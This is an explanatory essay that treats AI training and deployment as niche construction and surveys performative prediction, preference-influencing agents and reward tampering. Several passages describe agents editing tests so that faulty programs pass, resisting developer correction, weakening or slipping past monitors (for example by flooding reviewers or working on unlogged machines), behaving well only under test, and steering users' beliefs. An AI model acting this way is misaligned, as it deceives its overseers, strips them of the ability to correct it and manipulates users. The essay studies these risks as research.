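Gradient updates, the small parameter adjustments made in training, help determine which behaviours persist. So do developers' choices about which versions to keep and users' choices about which products to adopt.

| In biology | Gradient updates | Developers' choices | Users' adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | The model in training | A line of models | A product, or one running copy with its files |
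| Variant | An answer or action, or the computation behind it | A saved version or a design | A rival product or copy |
| Selection pressure | Rewards, labels, ratings | Test scores, cost, safety reviews | Usefulness, price, trust |
| Inheritance | Adjusted parameters | Reused parameters, data and code | Saved files, settings, habits of use |
| Environment | Training tasks, data, graders | Test suites, budgets, regulations | Workplaces, the web, other software |

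What counts as a variant is the least settled part of the analogy. Two different computations can produce the same answer now and different answers later, so some researchers prefer to treat the computation as what selection acts on. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation within the AI that influences its actions. The term comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, in which a pattern's final influence depends both on selection and on how likely the pattern was to begin with. The initial likelihood matters because training cannot reinforce what a model never does. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no answer displayed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

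People also select among running copies of the same model. Examples in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) include a customer who gives the next job to the copy that completed the last one, and a platform that cuts off a copy for breaking a rule. The paper represents all such procedures by a reward frequency, or how often each action earns a reward in each situation, regardless of who judges it. In a sandbox (a closed test environment) where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, finishing always earns a reward, even when a person might have objected. In these terms, an agent constructs its niche when its actions change the reward frequency that it or a later agent faces.

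In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list selection pressures among seven risk factors. They are concerned that training, and selection by the people who deploy and use agents, can produce undesirable behaviour. For instance, competition between agents might favour undesirable dispositions, and agents might also pick them up from human data. They put feedback loops under a different risk factor, destabilising dynamics. Niche construction falls under both, because agents change the pressures that then select among agents.

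*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) uses the term "niche construction" in extending its evolutionary account of AI to developments of early 2026, such as the coordination of several agents. Agents that write the software in which later agents work fit the biological definition rather well. The paper's formula for fitness is a weighted sum of capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local requirements. A regulated European bank might give trust a weight of 0.35, while a Silicon Valley startup might give capability 0.45. The weights depend only on the environment, so, as in the first of Lewontin's two pairs of equations, the environment selects the system but the system does not change the environment. A model of niche construction would need another equation to describe how deployed systems alter the weights. The paper also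 leaves the full calibration of its framework against data to future work.

### Side effects, reinforced changes and pursued goals

A system can change its own conditions without planning to, and without anything in its training having favoured the change. For example, a coding agent's reward might be the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second model that rates answers. If the agent leaves a script in a shared folder and later agents use it, the script is a side effect if it had no influence on the reward.

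Suppose the agent sometimes edits a test so that a faulty program passes. Such edits are reinforced changes, because they raise the reward and training then makes them more frequent. The agent doesn't need to represent the reward, just as a thrush doesn't need to know about fitness to break snails on a stone.

In the third case, the agent works out that editing the test would raise its score or stop developers from correcting the agent later, and makes the edit for that reason. The agent is then pursuing the changed conditions as a goal. The edited file may look the same in all three cases, and one case can turn into another, as when a side effect happens to raise the reward and training then reinforces it.

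Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, draws a related distinction between reward hacking (taking unintended actions that earn high reward) and reward seeking (reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it). In a well-known example of hacking without seeking, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points but had no concept of reward. The reverse also occurs, as when a model considers rigging some tests, concludes that a grader would probably catch it, and does the task honestly. Meinke's point is that good behaviour does not show what motivates it.

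Each claim needs its own evidence. To show a side effect, researchers need only show that the system changed its surroundings. To show reinforcement, they could repeat the training without the payoff and see whether the behaviour still becomes more common. To show a goal, they could move the payoff, tell the system about it, and see whether it switches to whatever now brings about the same result.

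Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several kinds of AI that would pursue their own selection. One kind chooses actions for the reward in the current training episode, and another for the return that training assigns to the single action. The essay treats these as idealised types whose boundaries blur. They have different reasons to alter their surroundings. For example, an agent that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from a change whose benefits come after the episode ends.

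Whether ordinary training produces such agents is an open question. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind, whereas reasoning about the grader can earn reward on all of them. In the model, enough variety makes reward seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

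Experiments have produced mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made a model more inclined to please its grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the original result, but it is a good reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward seeker.

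### Route one: training inputs and ratings

When developers train a recommender on clicks, the constructor is the version that chose what people saw, and the recipient is the next version.

A company can test whether the recommender changed its data by randomly assigning users to two versions of it and comparing their clicks. It can then train identical copies of a model on the two sets of clicks. If these copies differ more than copies trained on random halves of a single set, the change in the data changed the model. Nobody can copy a population of beavers and rerun its evolution, so AI researchers can test this more easily than biologists can, provided the company gives them access.

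Ratings and other human feedback could change in a similar way. Suppose people learn facts from a chatbot and later repeat them in their questions, which makes the suggestions in those questions more accurate. Training for correct answers might then favour agreement with users more strongly, as it seems to have done in some of the arithmetic runs with accurate hints. This chain is conjecture, but researchers could measure every step. The change in people's questions would begin as a side effect. To call it a reinforced change, researchers would have to show that training made the chatbot teach people more because teaching them had led to higher scores.

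### Route two: text, code and tools left for later models

Models write web pages, code and documentation, and later models train on them or use them. This is the closest parallel to ecological inheritance, because the material can outlast the model that wrote it. The later model may belong to another company. In the earlier equation dE/dt = aO − bE, a code library that thousands of programs depend on has a small decay rate *b*, while a forum post that nobody reads after a week has a large one.

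Finding machine-written text in a training set shows only that the environment has changed. To complete the test, researchers would train otherwise identical models with and without that text and compare their behaviour. They would also have to replace the machine-written text with human text of similar length and subject, because removing it alone would reduce the amount of training data.

Even a clear difference would usually be evidence of a side effect, because the model that wrote a library has normally finished training by the time a later model benefits from it, so it receives no reward for that benefit. Developers could create this feedback by generating training data with whichever older model produces the most capable successors. They would then be selecting models for how their output affects later models.

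### Route three: memory and files

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and these notes can change an agent's behavior without changing its parameters. For example, an agent might write that a certain check is slow and can be skipped, then read the note the next day and skip the check.

A note with instructions for an agent's next step influences its behaviour, as a shopping list would, but that alone is not selection. Selection occurs when some notes or some copies of the agent survive at the expense of others. For example, the agent may keep instructions that seemed to work and delete the rest, or a customer may keep hiring the copy with the most useful files. The recipient of this selection is the model together with its files, since the model alone has not changed.

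The experiment is easy to run. Researchers can start several copies of the agent from the same state, leave some with their own notes, give others blank files or another agent's notes, and record how each copy behaves and which notes last. If erasing the files restores the old behaviour, the inheritance was in the files. To meet the test's selection requirement, the researchers would also have to show that a note changed which later notes or copies survived.

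### Route four: the tests and people that oversee the system

An agent can change its oversight conditions without tampering with a monitor. If it submits far more code than its reviewers can read, they may start approving changes after a glance and miss faults they would once have caught. An agent that moves its work to a computer that doesn't log activity has changed its conditions by relocating, as a lizard does when it moves to a warmer spot. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test exploits the test without changing it, which is closer to camouflage than to niche construction.

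Disabling a monitor meets only the first part of the three-part test. The other two parts require evidence that the weaker monitoring changed which versions developers kept, retrained or withdrew, and that later versions behaved differently as a result. Developers could get some of this evidence by sending a random sample of the agent's work to a second set of reviewers whom the agent cannot affect, then working out which versions they would have rejected based on those reviews. If a company repairs the monitor before deciding which versions to keep, retrain or withdraw, the loop stops at its first step.

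Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a much larger claim of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less need to respond to people, whose loss of influence in one area makes it harder for them to correct the others, even if no AI system seeks power.

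In niche construction terms, the change would mostly be a side effect of many separate deployments, and its recipients would include both the institutions and the later AI systems they select. The argument is right that watching for a single scheming system would miss this process. But employers, governments and customers decide whether to adopt AI, so for now people are at least as much the constructors as the systems are. Governments can also pass laws against the results. To establish the full loop, researchers would have to show that AI adoption changed what an institution rewards, that the change favoured different AI systems, and that the institution would not have moved the same way for other reasons. Collecting this evidence would take years, and they would have no second economy to use as a control.

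### Where the analogy is weak

The lack of reproduction is a fairly small problem, since Price's equation does not require it. Copying a model is easy to mistake for reproduction, though. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can duplicate a model cheaply and spread its training cost over millions of instances. But identical copies have the same parameters, so selection among them can act only on differences in their files, instructions or circumstances.

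Developers also choose the objective, which makes training more like breeding than like natural selection. Even breeders get more than they choose. Soubki and colleagues recall the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev began to breed for tameness in 1959, which within a few generations also had spotted coats and floppy ears. A breeder of foxes cannot do much about that, but a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for an unwanted trait:

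r = r_task − λs

Here *s* scores the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. Using this penalty requires someone to have noticed the trait and found a reliable way to score it. Developers can also delete files, restore an old version or rebuild a test environment. In the equation for ecological inheritance, this amounts to resetting the environment to its starting value. Developers have far less control over text that has already spread across the web.

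Other critics doubt that evolution is a good guide to AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues against using human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Evolution selected genes that set up a brain's learning process, and most of what each brain learned was lost at death, whereas training adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, and what the model learns stays in them. This is a strong objection to predicting an AI's future from human evolution. It is a weaker objection to using Price's equation, which requires only that some behaviours become more likely and others less likely. This difference also suggests that a modified environment could affect AI systems faster than animals, because whatever a model learns there can carry over directly to the next version.

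The most serious difficulty concerns reinforced changes and comes from how developers divide training into episodes. In Lehmann's model, construction that lowers the builder's own fitness spreads only if enough of the benefit goes back to carriers of the gene for it. Training has a similar requirement. Suppose eight copies of an agent attempt the same task, and one spends time improving a shared code library. The work lowers its own reward by 0.1 and would raise every copy's reward by 0.5 in the next round. If training compares the eight attempts, this one scores below average, and such work becomes less likely. In the next round, all eight attempts gain the same 0.5, so the gain cancels out of the comparison and does not reinforce the library work. If the developers reset the library between rounds, the benefit never arrives.

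The result changes if the benefit arrives within the episode, as when an agent edits a test and collects the reward minutes later. Longer episodes give more time for this to happen. Developers may also choose between whole training runs by their final performance, which credits a model for improvements that no single episode rewarded. A training set-up can contain an incentive of this kind without its designers noticing. Side effects can occur even when the agent gains nothing from them, such as when it leaves a cluttered code library for the next model.

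## Mathematical models of learners that change their own data

A bank that predicts loan defaults can help cause them. If its model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the resulting defaults, so the first model has changed the second one's training data even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

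Economists worried about such effects long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people would act on a published forecast and change the outcome. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate the argument with a square that has the forecast on its horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on its vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge without a jump must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

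### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. The rule that assigns a distribution to each model is the distribution map. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point *z*. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

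PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the data do not depend on θ. Here they do, so a model can lower its risk either by fitting the data better or by changing the data. The model with the lowest performative risk is called performatively optimal.

Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data and fit the next model to them:

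θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is the best fit to that data, but another model, which would produce different data, might do better on the data it produced.

Using a distribution map means assuming the first part of the three-part test, that the deployed model changes the training data. These mathematical models can therefore show what would happen to the deployed model's successor if a particular bank or recommender had such an influence, but not whether it does.

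### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each toss comes with a feature *x*, which is +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is

½ + μx + εθx

μ is the feature's own effect on the coin, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. If both are 0.2, a model fitted without accounting for its own influence would use θ = 0.2. Deploying it raises the feature's total effect to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

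The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. With squared error as the loss, the three models compare as follows when *x* is +1 (the case of −1 is the mirror image):

| θ | Forecast of heads | Actual frequency of heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ignores its influence) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, yet the optimal model has a lower loss while overstating the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points. This is possible because expected squared error has two parts. If heads has probability *p*, the first part is p(1 − p), which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the squared gap between the forecast and *p*. Overstating the chance of heads adds 0.004 to the second part, but it also pushes the coin further from 50:50, which makes the toss easier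 to predict and cuts the first part from 0.1875 to 0.179.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing loss "learning" and "steering". Suppose a developer is using the stable model and considers replacing it with the optimal one. On the existing data, the optimal model has a loss of 0.194, which is higher than the stable model's 0.1875, so ordinary retraining would not select it. Its loss falls to 0.183 only after it is deployed, and the entire drop comes from steering.

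This distinction matches the one between side effects and reinforced changes. Retraining moves the coin, but it scores every candidate on existing data, so no candidate gains from the movement it would cause. A company that deploys several versions and keeps whichever then performs best rewards steering, whether or not it means to. The company's selection procedure can therefore matter more than the model's design.

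### When retraining settles down

The coin settles quickly because its influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this, which uses three numbers.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by a distance of 1, their data distributions differ by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting the probability moved times how far it moves.
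- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower limit on how steeply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best ones. A large γ means a narrow bowl with a well-defined bottom.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss, with respect to the parameters, can change when a data point or a parameter changes.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

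Changing the model by a distance of 1 shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is less than 1, two different starting models get closer together with every round. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, and each round reduces the distance to a fifth of what it was, so the gap to 0.25 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

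Retraining may never settle if the data respond abruptly to the model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above ½ and 1 whenever it is below ½. A traffic forecast might behave a little like this, since drivers avoid roads they expect to be congested. If the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so retraining makes it predict 0. Every outcome is then 1, so retraining makes it predict 1 again, and the cycle repeats. Each prediction has a squared error of 1, the largest possible. A model that always predicted ½ would have a squared error of only ¼, but retraining never produces that model.

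The condition is tight, meaning that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants adjust details such as their number of credit lines to look more creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change their details only a little and diverged when they could change them a lot. The applicants' details came from a real credit data set, but the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants responded.

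A stable model can still be a reasonable substitute for the optimal one. When the loss is strongly convex, the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes as a data point changes. The choice between them therefore matters little when a model only weakly influences its data (small ε), but the theory guarantees much less for systems with strong influence.

### Strong influence and stable signals

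Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, addresses strong influence directly. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. If *f* is the prediction, the average watch time is s + φf, where *s* reflects the video's quality and φ is the strength of the feedback. The coin has the same form. Retraining with a penalty λ on large predictions gives

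fₜ₊₁ = (s + φfₜ)/(1 + λ)

If *s* is 2 minutes and φ is 1.5, predictions that start at 2 minutes rise to 5, 9.5 and 16.25 without a penalty, and keep growing. With λ = 1 they settle at 4. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty produces convergence however strong the positive feedback is, and that the resulting predictions are proportional to quality. If φ is exactly 1 and there is no penalty, no stable model exists. The penalty makes predictions less accurate, because a video with a prediction of 4 minutes gets 8 minutes of viewing. That inaccuracy is acceptable if the platform only wants to rank its videos.

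The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Without a penalty, a 2-minute video with φ = 0.6 settles at 5 minutes, while a better video, with *s* = 3 and φ = 0.2, settles at 3.75. Hardt's equations also cover this case, in which a video can rank first because its audience is easy to steer.

The same equations can be used to measure a model's influence. In the coin example, retraining changed θ first by 0.04 and then by 0.008, and the ratio of these changes, 0.2, is the feedback strength. Subtracting the feedback from the second model's θ gives the feature's own effect, 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. Three successive models are therefore enough to calculate the stable point without further retraining. This works only if nothing else changes the data in the meantime, and Hardt shows that the calculation fails when the signal or the feedback drifts.

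### Data with a memory

So far, a model's data have depended only on the model in use, as if the world forgot every earlier one. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. In their version the new distribution depends on the previous distribution and the current model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Tr is called the transition map. One of their examples is a population that responds gradually:

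dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

A share δ of the data reflects the current model, and the rest carries over from the previous round. When δ is 1, this is the original theory. When δ is small, old models keep shaping the data long after the developer has replaced them. This resembles ecological inheritance, in which old earthworm burrows continue to shape the soil.

Give the coin a memory with δ = 0.1, and start from data that no model has influenced. Retraining now follows the rule

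θₜ₊₁ = 0.92θₜ + 0.02

The stable value is still 0.25, but the sequence from 0.2 begins 0.204, 0.208, 0.211. Reaching 0.24 takes 20 retrainings with memory, compared with one without it. The effect fades equally slowly. If the developer switches to a model that always forecasts 50 per cent, which has no influence on the coin, more than half of the old distortion remains after six rounds.

The delay makes influence easy to misjudge. A one-round experiment would find only a tenth of a new model's eventual effect on the data. Using Hardt's ratio without allowing for memory would overestimate the influence, because persistence in the data would be mistaken for influence by the current model. The first two changes are 0.004 and 0.00368, which gives a feedback strength of 0.92 when the true value is 0.2.

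Memory also makes convergence harder to guarantee. Brown and colleagues require ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β, where ε now limits the data's response to both the model and the earlier data. When γ and β are equal, ε must be below ½, compared with 1 in the original theorem. They show that the stricter limit is sometimes necessary, using an example in which the outcome equals 1 + εd + εθ, where *d* is the previous outcome. If ε is 0.6, retraining from 1 gives 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, without converging. In other cases the condition is stricter than necessary. The coin with memory violates it, because old data have a weight of 0.9, but still converges.

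In the team's simulations of loan applicants, strong responses led to cycles that had not appeared in the version without memory. They tried both a gradual response and a population of three groups that reacted to the lender's model at different speeds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the data depend on every model deployed so far. It defines a sequence of models as stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced.

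### Accurate predictions that nobody should want

Morgenstern asked whether social events can be predicted accurately. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that they can, and that an algorithm can find such predictions efficiently. The proof requires that outcomes stay within fixed limits and that predictions change only the outcomes, not the features they are based on. It does not require people's responses to vary smoothly with the predictions.

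Accuracy here means that the predictions pass a chosen collection of tests. If *p* is the prediction, *y* the outcome and *c* a test, then the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

must be close to zero for every test. A test might pick out borrowers under 30, for example, and check whether they default as often as the model says. With *n* observations the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as fast as in ordinary learning. The method trains a forecaster on a stream of cases and saves the model from every step. For each new case it picks one of the saved models at random.

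A forecaster can overcome abrupt responses by randomizing its predictions. In the example that alternated between 1 and 0, it could predict 0.49 half of the time and 0.51 the other half. The outcomes would then be 1 and 0 equally often, and their average would match the average prediction. A test that separated 0.49 from 0.51 would detect the mismatch between each prediction and its outcomes, but tests that vary only gradually with the prediction would not.

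Perdomo also proves that accurate predictions of this kind can have the highest performative risk of any model and explain none of the variation in outcomes, even though they are always stable for suitable sets of tests. Suppose, for example, that depositors trust a forecaster so much that the chance of a bank run equals whatever chance the forecaster announces. A forecast of 50 per cent is perfectly accurate, but its expected squared error of 0.25 is the highest possible. Forecasts of zero and 100 per cent are just as accurate and have no error, but the first prevents the run and the second ruins the bank. The forecaster therefore cannot choose between these outcomes by minimising prediction error, and somebody has to put a value on the outcomes themselves.

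This problem occurs in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict which patients are likely to die. If doctors respond to a high score by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, and the death then counts as a correct prediction. Conversely, if a high score for the risk of readmission to hospital prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient well, the model appears to have been wrong.

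### The state of the theory

Researchers know much more about finding stable models than optimal ones, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A developer can check that a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data and seeing whether retraining changes it. Checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce, which takes either many deployments or a good mathematical description of how people respond. Even when the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model, the performative risk may not be bowl-shaped, so gradual improvement may not find the lowest point.

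It is still an open question when the two kinds of model coincide. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) lists finding natural conditions for this as future work.

The larger gap is practical. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, write that practitioners lack a straightforward way to assess what kind of influence a model has in a given case and how severe it is. The distribution map also combines mechanisms that call for different remedies. A lender may change its training data by charging high interest rates that cause defaults. It may also change the data without affecting anyone's finances, because it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Both are feedback loops, but randomly approving a few applicants who would otherwise be rejected would fix only the missing data.

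### Agents that can change what people want

A forecaster that retrains on existing data has no incentive to steer its future data. A reinforcement learning agent often does, because it chooses actions for their later consequences, which can include changes in the people who judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this formally. The standard model of reinforcement learning has states, actions and one fixed reward function. The paper adds the state of mind of the person judging the agent, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state of mind determines how the person rates each action, and the agent's actions can change it.

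In their main example an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first dislikes this and rates it −100. But once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates further ones at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them over *H* steps, showing conspiracy theories throughout earns

−100 + 100(H − 1)

The system gets no reward for leaving Bob alone, so influencing him yields more total reward whenever there are more than two steps. The original Bob would want the system never to influence him, and the converted Bob would want it always to, so no behaviour is best by both standards.

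Carroll and colleagues say that an agent influences a person's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every behaviour that is optimal under it has such an effect. Biologists need the same kind of comparison for the third part of the three-part test.

No planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Shortening the horizon removes some, since an agent that plans two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. The team proves for a simple class of cases that a long enough horizon makes influence optimal whenever the changed person would give higher average ratings. But some influence is worthwhile only over short horizons. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead will choose it and one that plans further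 ahead may not.

The alternative is to change whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can pay for making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences and still reward influence |
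| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up better development, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the AI | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
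| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Inaction may be the only acceptable choice |

Optimizing initial reward can still lead an agent to change a person's preferences and then ignore the new ones. It seems the safest option at first because only the old preferences count, so the agent gains nothing from creating new ones. The team's example is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves the original Derek encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original preferences.

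The team proposes ParetoUD, which accepts a behaviour only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction. Among those behaviours, it selects one for which any alternative that is better for one version is worse for another. It permits a tutor to change a student's mind if the student would approve both before and after, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

Current training methods resemble some of the riskier objectives. Training recommenders on clicks resembles real-time reward. Chatbot developers often train on people's choices between finished answers, which resembles final reward and could favour flattery or hidden mistakes. These matches are approximate, and the results concern optimal behaviour, whereas a real agent might never discover a way to influence its users. But every objective in the analysis has a serious drawback, even under the assumption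 that developers know exactly how preferences change.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should stop treating people's preferences as fixed targets and instead govern the way AI systems affect how those preferences develop. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to those people on reflection. This describes the problem sensibly, but Bob, once converted, might also say on reflection that he accepts his new views.

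### When an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward

An agent can also raise its measured reward without doing the task or changing people's preferences, by interfering with the process that turns their judgements into reward. This is called reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two forms of it. The agent may change the reward function, for example by editing its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. It may instead feed the function false information, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS fault to appear to have arrived.

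They analyse both with causal influence diagrams. Squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent other features of the world, and diamonds represent rewards. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. In a standard set-up with an editable reward function, the path

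action → reward function → reward

exists, so tampering may pay. If a design removes every such path, it removes the incentive, however capable the agent is. The reverse does not hold. A path shows that an incentive is possible, not that it exists or that an agent will act on it.

Everitt and colleagues test agent designs on a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent gets the most reward by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

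One remedy is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. Changing the function then brings no direct reward. But an agent that foresees how a corrected function would alter its later behaviour has a reason to prevent the correction, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. This agent has no reason to seek or avoid correction, so it passes the user, accepts the change and gathers diamonds. However, it does not protect its reward function from accidents or prepare for corrections it could have foreseen.

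Repeated retraining works in much the same way. It evaluates each new model on data from the current one, just as this agent evaluates the future with its current reward function. In both cases the learner gets no credit for changing the data or reward function used to evaluate it, though such changes can still happen as side effects, as they did with the coin.

Another remedy is to make the agent learn what the user wants, treating corrections as evidence. Such an agent visits the user as early as it can. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, but it may seek more evidence than the user wishes to give, and in an extreme case might interrogate the user by force. Its designers also have to specify in advance how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

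A variant avoids that specification by using the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless course of action. The agent cannot influence that choice, because it belongs to an imagined world in which the agent behaved differently. But the agent has to predict that world correctly, which may take a lot of computing. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined world.

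False information needs a different solution. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Everitt and colleagues analyse Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world, not on what the camera shows. An agent that knows it has taped up a picture does not believe that it has found a diamond. The proposal works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to distort them. Interpreting the beliefs is difficult when they are thousands of numbers inside a neural network.

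All of these guarantees assume that the diagram is missing no relevant arrows. For instance, the designs that use the current reward function assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other agents can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it, perhaps to convince them that it will cooperate. Even an agent with no reason to tamper still pursues whatever its reward function specifies, so in the grid world it keeps collecting rocks until it happens to pass the user.

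## Simulations of learners and recommenders that change their users

A learner that plans ahead can gain by changing the people who judge it. Developers can try to prevent this by training a short-sighted learner, which counts only its present reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in simulations that this precaution can fail when developers add a second layer of training on top of the first.

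"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learner's data that the learner's own behaviour causes. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy rises if the recommender learns what readers like, but it also rises if readers with unpredictable tastes leave. The site's owners want only the first. Some shifts of this kind are welcome, such as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

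### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. A present incentive is revealed to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

At the news site, the incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. It stays hidden from a recommender whose training ignores how today's articles affect tomorrow's audience. Running several recommenders for a month and keeping the most accurate one takes that effect into account, and may reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender might not act on it, perhaps because working out which articles repel which readers is too hard.

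Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams show whether an incentive is possible, while Krueger and colleagues test whether a training method responds to an existing incentive. Developers often unknowingly hide incentives from a learner, for example by training on old data. They can also unknowingly reveal those incentives by changing the training method, even if they don't change how the learner is scored.

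Hiding the incentive to change people's preferences is also different from rewarding a learner for preserving them. That reward would give the learner a reason to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" for hidden incentives, borrowing the programmers' term for a small check of a single property. Each test is so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals. Each offers two ways to score well, one of which works by changing the learner's future data. The more a learner uses that method, the more it fails the test.

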